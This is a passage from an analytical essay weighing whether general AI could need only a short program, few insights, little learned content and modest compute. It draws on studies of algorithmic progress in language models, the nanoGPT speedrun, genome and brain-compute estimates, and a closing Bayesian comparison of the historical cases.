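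Small changes in the exponents have a large effect over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The total has also changed between versions of the paper, and was 6,930 in their ICML 2026 abstract, about twice the latest figure. The share from scale-dependent changes has changed much less. It is 88% at 2023 compute in the latest version, and MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where they did the work, earlier gave it as 91% at 2025 compute.

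The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the short passages used in the experiments, only 128 tokens long, probably favoured the LSTM, because LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of long passages.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely accepts the criticism of his figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he agrees that much of what looks like a stream of new algorithms may be the effect of scaling up a handful of them. But he objects to extrapolating so far from one set of small experiments, and he thinks better data explains much of the remaining progress. His best guess is still that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50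 times. That estimate includes better data and training after pretraining, so it doesn't directly contradict the slower rate for design alone.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts was the largest of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treated as equally effective at every scale. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter of a layer to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many smaller networks, and a learned router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 such networks in a layer and uses eight for each token, plus one more that processes every token. This lets the model store much more without much more computation per token.

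Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier work that this gives a gain of at most 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites newer studies with larger figures. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If a gain of 7 held for the models of 2023, the total in the table would rise to about 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of it.

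Using an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought also gives a total gain of 21,400 with the actual growth in compute, but only 155 if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155 comes from the transformer.

More compute may even make such discoveries easier. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so the improvement would be obvious. At a small scale, a clumsy first version might have looked no better than a well-tuned older design.

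### Did scale favour these ideas, or did researchers look for them?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the pattern. They suggest that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing rapidly. Someone who expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for a method that gets the most out of a small training run. If compute stopped growing, researchers might start to find such methods.

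If this is right, the record is a poor guide to how little compute AGI could need, because it describes the improvements that well-funded laboratories wanted. Sutton's histories have the same problem, since they also come from a period when compute kept getting cheaper. Competitions at a small, fixed scale are one way to test the explanation.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest of this kind. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight H100 GPUs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the starting time in early 2024 as 45 minutes. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, a 19-fold speedup in under two years.

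In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (March 2026), Hans Gundlach analyses the contest and estimates that almost all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. Faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The total saving had reached a factor of about 30, which he averages over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 to get 1.6 times a year. No single idea comparable to the transformer was responsible. Most records improved only slightly on the previous one, and changes to the architecture contributed the most overall.

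The speedrun is evidence against the claim that small improvements add up to very little. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach calculates a gain of 6.8 from the speedrun's rate of progress, compared with 2.85 from his own experiments, which he thinks probably missed some innovations. The speedrun also supports Cunningham and colleagues' explanation, since people who set out to save compute at a small scale saved a lot of it in a short time.

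But the contestants also tuned their methods closely to one model size, one text collection and one target. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. Even so, the speedrun's gains are only slightly smaller on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the improvements therefore seem real and roughly independent of scale, which would make them useful to a team with little compute.

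Further progress now also takes a lot of compute. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let two AI programming agents work for two weeks on a related contest, in which they could change only the training method and a few settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar result from METR, in which agents working on nanoGPT found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. As with Stockfish, finding a more efficient program took far more compute than running it.

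### What cheaper training runs consist of

Willison (2026) quotes a larger figure from Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and in January 2026 Karpathy beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, but it includes cheaper hardware and better text as well as better design. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

```
6 (hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (data) = 600
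```

Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his figures are guesses to check whether the numbers fit together. Using the work of Gundlach and colleagues and allowing for what they left out, he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance of parameters and text, better learning methods have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

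One commenter listed many innovations from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a training method that the commenter credited with a factor of 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these came after the period they had studied, which ended in 2023. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of between 3 and 5 to a factor of 10. The speedrun's 30-fold improvement suggests that his estimate may still be too low for small models.

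Byrnes is interested in this history because it bears on whether takeoff would be sudden. If researchers who adopt a new approach to AI quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, a small project that discovered the right approach could go from a first working version to a very capable one without years of outside help. If thousands of small improvements were needed instead, other groups would have time to notice and catch up. He thinks language models fit the first case better, but calls the analogy weak evidence.

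### How many insights, and how much hardware

These measurements support the expectation that a few insights matter greatly. Hanson counted each deep insight as one doubling, but by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer alone was worth more than eight doublings of compute in 2023. The improvement didn't need a long program either. nanoGPT defines a transformer in a short piece of code, and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction changes only two numbers, the size of the model and the length of its training.

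The count of insights shouldn't be taken too literally, though. The eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 built on attention, residual connections and other ideas published over the previous few years. Gundlach and colleagues compared complete designs, so their figure of 352 measures the value of the whole combination. Hanson could fairly describe the transformer as a rearrangement of existing parts, although an unusually valuable one.

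The case for modest hardware is much weaker. The same transformer was worth only three doublings at the smallest scale where Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM. Most of its value in 2023 depended on developers having thousands of times more compute than in 2017, so a small team that knew the idea could not have obtained the same benefit. Ho and colleagues likewise found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

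Whether a small team could make such a discovery depends on whether its advantage is visible at small scale. The original transformer trained in three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, and it was already far ahead of LSTMs at that scale. The mistake in the 2020 scaling advice was much harder to find. According to Forethought, the 2020 advice and its replacement perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP and differ by a factor of ten or more at the scale of the largest models. A team limited to one machine could have found the transformer, but it would have had no practical reason to question the 2020 advice.

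Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different approach that needs very little compute and doesn't depend on a large body of training text. The history of language models can't rule that out, since it covers only the approaches people have tried. But it includes no case of a new design that let a small training run match the leading models of its day, which is the kind of example he needs.

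## The human brain as an example of a compact design

The human brain is the best example of a design that learns a great deal from little data. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years, and Chinchilla was trained on several thousand times as much text. Yet people learn languages, trades and sciences with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. If a short program can produce that brain, then a compact general intelligence is possible, whatever the history of AI suggests about the designs people have tried so far.

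### How much fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the information that a human genome can hold with the information needed to list every connection in a brain:

```
genome:  3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits               = 6 × 10^9 bits     (750 megabytes)
wiring:  10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each   = 10^14 connections
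         10^14 connections × 37 bits             = 3.7 × 10^15 bits  (about 460 terabytes)
ratio:                                             about 600,000
```

Each letter of DNA takes two bits because there are four possible letters. Each connection takes 37 bits because it takes that many yes-or-no choices to pick out one target among 10^11 neurons. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly more than his own figures give. He calls this a "genomic bottleneck" because everything a species has learned through evolution must pass through the genome to reach the next generation.

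A very small animal's genome has room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a complete list would take around 7 kilobytes. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain, so it can only hold rules for growing one.

Those rules are probably much shorter than the genome's 750 megabytes. The genome also has to build the liver and the skeleton, and natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of it. That would leave roughly 75 megabytes for the whole body. This is still about 2,500 times longer than nanoGPT's source code, but the genome is more impressive because we know that what it builds can do everything people do.

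A simple rule can generate any amount of wiring. If every neuron connected to its four nearest neighbours, for example, one sentence would specify the wiring of a brain of any size. Many connections may also be accidental, like the exact position of each leaf on a tree, and then nothing has to store them. So experience may not have to supply the other 460 terabytes. That figure measures how many ways a brain could be wired, and an adult may have learned far less.

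Zador thinks learning gets too much credit for animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, even when foster mothers of the other species raise them. An animal that is competent at birth usually leaves more offspring than one that needs a month of practice, so evolution favours innate skills. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that brains are not blank slates with one general learning method. Innate wiring also speeds up learning. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces on first sight, and afterwards they only have to learn to tell individual faces apart.

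Humans are the exception in his account, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Even so, he and the advocates of a simple core of intelligence disagree about what the short program contains. It could be one powerful learning method or hundreds of specialised head starts that evolution added separately. Either would fit in 75 megabytes, but the second would take far more insights to reproduce and be much more like the "supersystem" in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper.

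Small experiments have shown that genome-like compression works in artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one method, which imitates the molecules that help growing neurons find their partners. A small "genomic" network calculates the strength of each connection in a larger network from the labels of the two neurons it joins. If the larger network has 1,000 neurons with 20-bit labels, the labels take 20,000 bits, and together with the small network they replace a list of a million connection strengths. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compressing a network in this way pushes it towards simple, reusable circuits.

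*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks generated like this did as well as directly trained ones, although their connections contained far less information. They also handled harder versions of the tasks better. But there were only two tasks, telling whether a count was odd or even and comparing a signal with an earlier one held in memory. The experiments support the idea that short rules can produce useful wiring, but they don't show how long the rules for a human mind would have to be.

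The genome may also leave out information that a growing part of the body reliably gets from other parts or from the outside world, which *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls developmental compression. For example, a young mammal's visual system needs ordinary light and images to finish wiring itself. An engineer who copied only the genome's rules would have to supply such signals separately, much as someone who copies a short Python program also needs Python.

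### Byrnes's case for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes uses the brain to defend something close to the old basement scenario. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. In his view, developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

He cites the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as proof that the core exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the whole sheet as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. For readers who doubt this, he argues from the genome, which has to hold the design of the whole brain. That design changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used it, without modification, to invent farming, computers and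 rockets, which have no obvious connection with survival on the savannah.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory could be run as a program able to see, talk and do science. No existing simulation comes close to doing this. He infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

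Byrnes supports some of his claims much more fully than others:

| Claim | How he supports it |
|---|---|
| An undiscovered simple core of intelligence exists | He argues for it from the cortex, the genome and human history |
| Language models will never grow into superintelligence | He states it and declines to argue for it there |
| About one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch | He states it and refers readers to an earlier post |
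| Training would need 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022 | He states it, as part of the same belief |
| The path from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research | He introduces it with "I dunno, maybe" and gives several reasons |

The brain directly supports only the claim he argues for most carefully, that a compact design is possible. It gives only indirect evidence about how much compute that design would need, and almost none about how long people would need to perfect it.

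### Can language models run large projects?

Byrnes's argument depends on language models lacking something important, since otherwise the undiscovered core might be no better than what developers already have. As an example, he wrote in 2025 that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He said AIs at the time could do narrow pieces of such a project only if people kept stepping in to direct them.

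Few people could build such a company either, so failing this test doesn't show that a system lacks human-level intelligence. Byrnes's broader point is that people can pursue a large goal for years without anyone setting their tasks, but his picture of a system that manages only small fragments is out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) described models as working through tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a day. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

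A company still takes years to build, and five years contain more than 1,200 working days. Longer projects also have vaguer goals, and nobody can check each step. The evidence from late 2026 shows that models need less help than Byrnes's description implies, but it doesn't yet contradict his example.

He also had to explain why, if a simple core exists, thousands of well-funded researchers haven't found it. He answered that hard problems sometimes have elegant solutions, and said the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for a very long time, might turn out to have a simple proof. But the computer-checked proof published in November 2026 is 17 million lines long. Computer-checked proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, and first proofs are often longer than later ones, so a short proof may still be found. For now, the example doesn't support his argument. His other example, Judea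 Pearl's framework for cause and effect, is better because it is simple and ended decades of confusion among capable people.

The brain would remain an example of a different design even if language models met every reasonable definition of AGI. Their success would show that general intelligence doesn't require Byrnes's core, but people would still learn from far less text than the models do.

### How uniform is the cortex?

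The uniformity of the cortex matters because one circuit copied a hundred million times is far easier to explain than a hundred million different circuits. Zador reports that neuroscientists have long speculated about such a "canonical" circuit. Although the visual cortex handles light and the auditory cortex handles sound, their wiring is quite similar, with some peculiarities in each.

Experiments on young animals support the idea more strongly. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. When the ferrets grew up, they responded to lights that only the rerouted side could detect, and treated them as lights rather than sounds. Their vision on that side was less sharp than normal. In people who have been blind since early childhood, reading Braille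 by touch activates the visual cortex. A patch of cortex can evidently learn a job it didn't evolve to do, although not always as well as the patch that usually does it.

But the cortex is only roughly uniform. Its fourth layer is thick in the visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. Regions also differ in neuron density and in the types of cell they contain. The long-distance connections between regions are laid out in much the same way in everyone, which is why the area for recognising faces develops in about the same place in different people. The cortex also needs deeper structures, as Byrnes acknowledges. These include the thalamus, which relays signals to it, and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions.

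Roughly speaking, evolution used one basic circuit, adjusted it from region to region and connected the regions according to an inherited plan, which is compatible with a short program. A transformer is similar in some ways, since it repeats one kind of layer dozens of times and training makes the layers different. But the transformer's layer is easy to describe, whereas nobody can yet describe the cortical circuit well enough to build a working version. Uniformity is better evidence that the program is short than that it contains few insights, because a part can repeat 100 million times and still contain many separate inventions.

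Other mammals complicate the argument further. Zador notes that the basic organisation of the cortex already existed about 100 million years ago, and that there is no evidence of any fundamentally new principle in the human brain that is absent from a mouse's. This partly supports Byrnes, because it suggests that evolution made only a few additions to an old core to get from a mouse's brain to a human's. But mice have that core and can't do mathematics. One obvious difference is size. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, and a human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size made most of the difference, the cortex would be a good example of Sutton's bitter lesson, because it would be a general method whose results improved greatly with scale.

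### One lifetime of computation

Any claim that modest hardware could match a brain depends on how much computation a brain does. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. The method he trusted most counts the signals that pass between neurons. In simplified form:

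```
low:   10^14 connections × 0.1 signals per second × 1 FLOP each   = 10^13 FLOP per second
high:  10^15 connections × 1 signal per second × 100 FLOP each    = 10^17 FLOP per second
```

Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that do the same job as one part of the brain, such as the retina, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He stressed that no consensus exists, and that these methods don't reveal the minimum, because a program might do the same work more efficiently. Yudkowsky's guess about an ordinary desktop computer could therefore still be right, although a 2008 desktop was hundreds of times slower than the bottom of the main range.

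These figures are for running a brain. Multiplying them by the length of a life gives a rough figure for training one. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used about a billion seconds, or 32 years, in a 2020 report that tried to forecast powerful AI from biological comparisons.

Comparing this with the training of a leading model in 2026 requires a compute figure that companies mostly keep secret. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site to more than double its capacity by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a site that could do 40 such runs a month could do 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. But companies don't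 always train the largest model they can. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend, and that OpenAI departed from it. A round figure of 10^27 FLOP for 2026 is reasonable, but it could be several times too high or too low.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a 32-year lifetime | Compared with a training run of 10^27 FLOP |
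|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 10^22 | 100,000 times less |
| 10^15 (probably enough) | 10^24 | 1,000 times less |
| 10^17 (high end of the main range) | 10^26 | 10 times less |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance of needing more) | 10^30 | 1,000 times more |

Across the main range of estimates, a human brain uses less computation in a lifetime than a leading model's training run, and the middle estimate is 1,000 times less. This is the strongest evidence from the brain that general intelligence doesn't need a huge data centre. The uncertainty is enormous, but the middle estimate would have to be about 1,000 times too low for the brain to have no advantage.

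Cotra's own lifetime estimate is much higher than the brain's raw computation, though people sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives 10^27 FLOP, with a median of 10^28 after she ruled out amounts that companies could already afford. She reached 10^27 by multiplying the raw figure of 10^24 by about 1,000, partly because engineers' first versions of things tend to be less efficient than nature's. She gave this approach a 5% weight. Her estimate is for a machine built with the methods of 2020, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure for the brain itself.

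Byrnes is more optimistic than either estimate. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies a brain that does about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. His suggestion that a single gaming card could do the training in "many months" is more optimistic still. A top card manages roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so it would take about three years at full speed. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the data-centre chips on which many language models were trained. Ten of them would need about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind. Ten H100s are still cheap enough for a small company or a university department.

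Memory is a harder constraint than speed. If each of the brain's 10^14 connections took one byte, they would fill 100 terabytes, or more than 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. A design that fits on one card would have to do without nearly all of those connections. That may be possible. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of reading and memory to estimate that people retain about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. His tests left out physical skills and much of what people know but can't report, so the true figure is probably higher. But if his estimate was roughly right, most of the brain's storage capacity is redundant, and one card might be enough. Nobody knows whether a program can learn well without that spare capacity.

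### Does evolution's search count?

A baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so the figure of 10^24 FLOP for childhood may leave out most of the computation behind an adult's abilities. Zador argues that training an artificial network has to reproduce both what evolution put into the genome and what an animal learns during its life. If so, comparing a person's childhood with a language model's entire training overstates how much more efficiently people learn.

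People seem to learn quickly partly because of what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had some people play a simple video game and others play versions with disguised graphics, in which ladders didn't look like ladders and enemies didn't look dangerous. The rules were the same, but people took roughly ten times as long to finish when all the familiar cues were removed. Some of the knowledge they could no longer use was probably innate and some came from childhood, and the experiment can't separate the two. But it does show that an adult's quick learning is little evidence of how good the underlying learning algorithm is.

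Cotra estimated the cost of evolution's search from the first neurons onwards. She assumed that a typical animal in that period had a brain like that of a tiny worm:

```
10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP
```

That is 10^17 times the middle estimate for one lifetime and about 10^14 times a leading training run. A later analysis from the blog Planned Obsolescence, based on the energy available to animals, gave upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, which are a little lower. These estimates for evolution count only activity in the animals' brains. A computer that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the world they lived in, and nobody knows how detailed that simulation would have to be.

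Evolution's search counts toward the compute needed to find the brain's design, but not toward the compute needed to train another brain from that design, because evolution doesn't have to run again for each baby. A brain-like AI might likewise take little compute to train, but only after a search that used a lot of it, just as developers needed fast computers to find efficient chess programs.

People don't have to search the way evolution did, though. Evolution worked through random changes, and the feedback from each animal was little more than how many offspring it left, which also depended on disease, weather and luck. For most of those 600 million years, selection didn't especially favor intelligence. Researchers can reason about why something failed, test one part at a time and look inside a working brain. The figure of 10^41 is best read as a very loose upper limit on the computation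 the search would need, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%.

She also considered a search that would take less compute, for a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. This reflects the genomic bottleneck, since evolution had to find only the right 750 megabytes, not the right 10^14 connections. But even a small design can take a lot of compute to find, because it may take years of experience to show whether a change to a learning method helps, so each test would be very long. According to Epoch AI, her median for this approach is 10^33 FLOP, a million times more than a leading run in 2026, and she gives it a weight of 10%.

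Her report's largest error was to underestimate how fast people would find better designs. It assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Astral Codex Ten cites a later estimate of about 200%. But the same review reports no sign so far of the completely new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought would make her calculations irrelevant. Since 2020, researchers have instead found better versions of the existing approach.

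### From a working brain to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also concerns the search, but only its last part. He accepts that getting a brain-like system to do anything impressive may take a lot of work. He thinks most of the difficulty lies there, because such a system would not start by imitating human text. It would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did from random moves, and a method that could do that could probably keep improving. Developers could then add neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn. Developers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

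In a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter objected that the core of modern language models could be explained in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years of research to reach their present level. The commenter also expected early versions of a brain-like design to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. On this view, they would first become useful on large clusters, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Computer chess fits this objection well, since the efficient programs came years after Deep Blue.

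Byrnes replies that a slow rise would require an obstacle that takes years to remove, and he can't see what it would be. His inability to identify one isn't strong evidence, since researchers often don't notice obstacles until they run into them. The brain can't settle the matter because it is a finished product, which doesn't show how quickly AI would improve during development. The best evidence it provides is the short step from apes to humans, in which a modest change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in what a species could do. However, it's unclear how much of that change came from culture rather than the brain itself.

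### Culture as learned content

Robin Hanson has long held that humans surpassed other apes mainly because they became able to share what they learned and build on it. On his view, a human brain is powerful largely because of the knowledge it gets from other people. If he is right, the invention of farming and rockets is weaker evidence about the brain's design than Byrnes suggests, because no single brain invented either.

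The timing supports Hanson. People with bodies and brains much like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For about 96% of that time, people had the brain design that Byrnes credits with computers and rockets, yet they did not even farm. The genome has changed somewhat in the last few thousand years, but knowledge and population have changed far more.

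Explorers have also shown how little a capable adult can work out alone. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in central Australia, where Aboriginal people lived well. They copied the local people in eating nardoo, a kind of fern, but apparently didn't prepare it in the way that made it safe, and both died. They had the same kind of brain as the people around them but lacked a method that many generations had refined.

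Byrnes's best evidence on the other side is Nicaraguan Sign Language. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s and 1980s, the children had no shared language, and they created one with its own grammar. A language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't do that. The children clearly had a powerful ability that nobody had taught them. But they created the language as a group, and younger children who joined later made its grammar richer. Deaf children who grow up without other signers usually develop only a simpler system of gestures. The example shows that brains can create culture as well as absorb it, and that they create it much better in groups.

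About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain had done 10^24 FLOP, this shared effort would total roughly 10^35 FLOP. The true total is lower because so many people died young, but it is still far more than the 10^27 FLOP of a leading training run. A new system doesn't have to repeat this work, any more than a child does, because much of the result is already written down. Language models learn it from text, and a brain-like AI could do the same.

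So the brain counts against the idea that a finished AGI could know very little, though Byrnes doesn't claim that it could. He describes intelligence as the ability to work things out without already knowing them, and expects a new system to spend a day reading about an unfamiliar subject before it becomes an expert. How much it would have to read depends on the job. Someone who finishes a book a week for fifty years reads 2,600 books, which is more than enough to become competent in a profession and fits easily on a phone. A modest library could therefore be enough for a machine meant to replace one such person, but a machine meant to outdo the rest of the world, as in Hanson and Yudkowsky's original scenario, would need the knowledge of millions of specialists, including much that they have never written down.

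## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they count as evidence

None of the seven cases counts for or against a compact AGI in all four senses. In the table, "for" means a case favours compactness in the sense at the top of the column.

| Case | Short program | Few insights | Little learned content | Little compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko and Cyc | For: Cyc failed with 30 million handwritten rules | Unclear: nobody knows what Eurisko lacked | Against: Lenat blamed Eurisko's stall on missing knowledge | Unclear: Eurisko had one slow Lisp machine |
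| Chess | For: Stockfish lost about 2 Elo points by dropping a quarter of its code | For: at 12 plies, pruning can cut the work 300 million-fold | Against: 10.5 million parameters replaced the handwritten evaluation | For, in hindsight: a 1990s desktop could probably have matched Kasparov |
| Go | For: people supplied only the rules, the board's shape and its symmetries | Mixed: two changes added about 600 Elo points each, but KataGo relied on many small ones | Against: AlphaGo Zero had about 46 million parameters | Mixed: KataGo overtook a rival with a fiftieth of its compute, but only after others had succeeded |
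| Speech and images | For: the pronunciation dictionary disappeared | For: a deep network with 309 hours of speech matched an older method with 2,000 | Against: Whisper has 1.5 billion parameters | Mixed: AlexNet needed two gaming cards, later models far more |
| Scaling laws | For: nanoGPT has about 600 lines | Unclear: the curves cover one family of designs | Against: Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters | Against: ten times the compute lowers the loss by under 3% |
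| LSTMs to transformers | For: 300 lines define a transformer | For: two changes supply 88% of the estimated gain | Unclear: the experiments measured compute | Against: the transformer's gain is about 350 at 2023 compute but only 8 at small scale |
| Human brain | For: the genome holds at most 750 megabytes | Unclear: evolution may have added hundreds of separate tricks | Against: people with modern brains took almost 300,000 years to start farming | For: a lifetime probably takes a thousandth of a leading training run |

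The table's entries agree more within columns than within rows. Every case favours a short program, and nearly every case counts against a finished system that knows little. Both results arose because people stopped writing knowledge into programs and training put much more of it into parameters. The cases disagree about insights and compute.

The cases also differ in how much we can learn from them about AGI. A chess or Go program can generate its own experience in a perfect simulator, while a speech recogniser needs recordings and a person needs two decades among other people. Only language models and the brain have broad abilities, so they deserve more weight than the two board games. But the brain is a single finished example that nobody designed, so it sets an upper limit on what general intelligence requires and is little help in estimating the minimum.

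### How likely this record would be either way

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely with the claim true than with it false. In terms of odds:

```
new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if true / chance of the record if false)
```

The chances below are invented to illustrate the method. Each claim starts at even odds, so that the effects are easy to compare.

| Claim about AGI | Chance of this record if true | Chance if false | New odds | New probability |
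|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short program is enough | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 1 for | 73% |
| Few insights are missing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 to 1 for | 56% |
| Little learned content is enough | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 to 1 against | 9% |
| Modest hardware is enough | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 against | 40% |
| The first AGI will use modest hardware | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 against | 20% |

The two probabilities differ most for learned content. If AGI could work with little stored knowledge, somebody would probably have built at least one broad system that stores little and still performs well, and nobody has. The factor for short programs is smaller because short programs might have succeeded at chess and Go even if a general system needed a long one. For insights, the two probabilities are nearly equal because the record contains both large single gains and long series of small ones.

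How strongly the record counts against AGI on modest hardware depends on whether the claim is that it is possible or that it will come first. The record barely changes the odds that it is possible, because companies with growing budgets would likely have used their compute even if a desktop had been enough all along. Someone who started at 20 to 1 against would end at 30 to 1 against. The record counts more heavily against the prediction that the first AGI will use modest hardware, because if that were true, small machines should have produced more of the breakthroughs. They did produce some, including AlexNet and the original transformer, and without those examples 0.2 would be too high.

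The cases should not be counted separately, because the AI ones share methods and a cause, the falling price of compute. AlphaGo Zero borrowed its type of network from image recognition, and the Vision Transformer's architecture came from language models. Seven independent cases, each at 1.5 to 1 against a compact AGI, would multiply to 17 to 1, but if together they count as two, the odds are only 2.25 to 1. Sutton also chose his four histories because they fitted his lesson.

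### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, published *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay about ideas that win because they suit the available chips and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had convolutional networks and the main method of training them by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. The chips that eventually made them practical, GPUs, came from the video game industry. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections, which learned to detect cats. A year later a group at Stanford and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

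Some undiscovered or neglected design could be losing in the same way today. GPUs are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers at once, which suits transformers but not programs that must take many small steps in sequence. Researchers tend to drop a method that looks slow before anyone has spent years improving it.

The lottery doesn't explain everything, though. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs by counting operations, so the transformer's eightfold gain at small scale can't come from running faster on a GPU. At most, suitable chips explain why people put more work into transformers.

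Hooker's argument also supports the possibility of a compact AGI more than it supports the basement scenario. Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like system is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the chips ran that design at 1% of their usual efficiency, training would take as much chip time as 2 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary work, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. A large company that knew the design could easily pay for that. A small team with ten H100s would need six years instead of three weeks.

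### First successes use too much compute

The first successes in chess and Go used far more compute than the tasks turned out to need. By a rough estimate, Deep Blue examined at least 25,000 times as many positions as Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level, and KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

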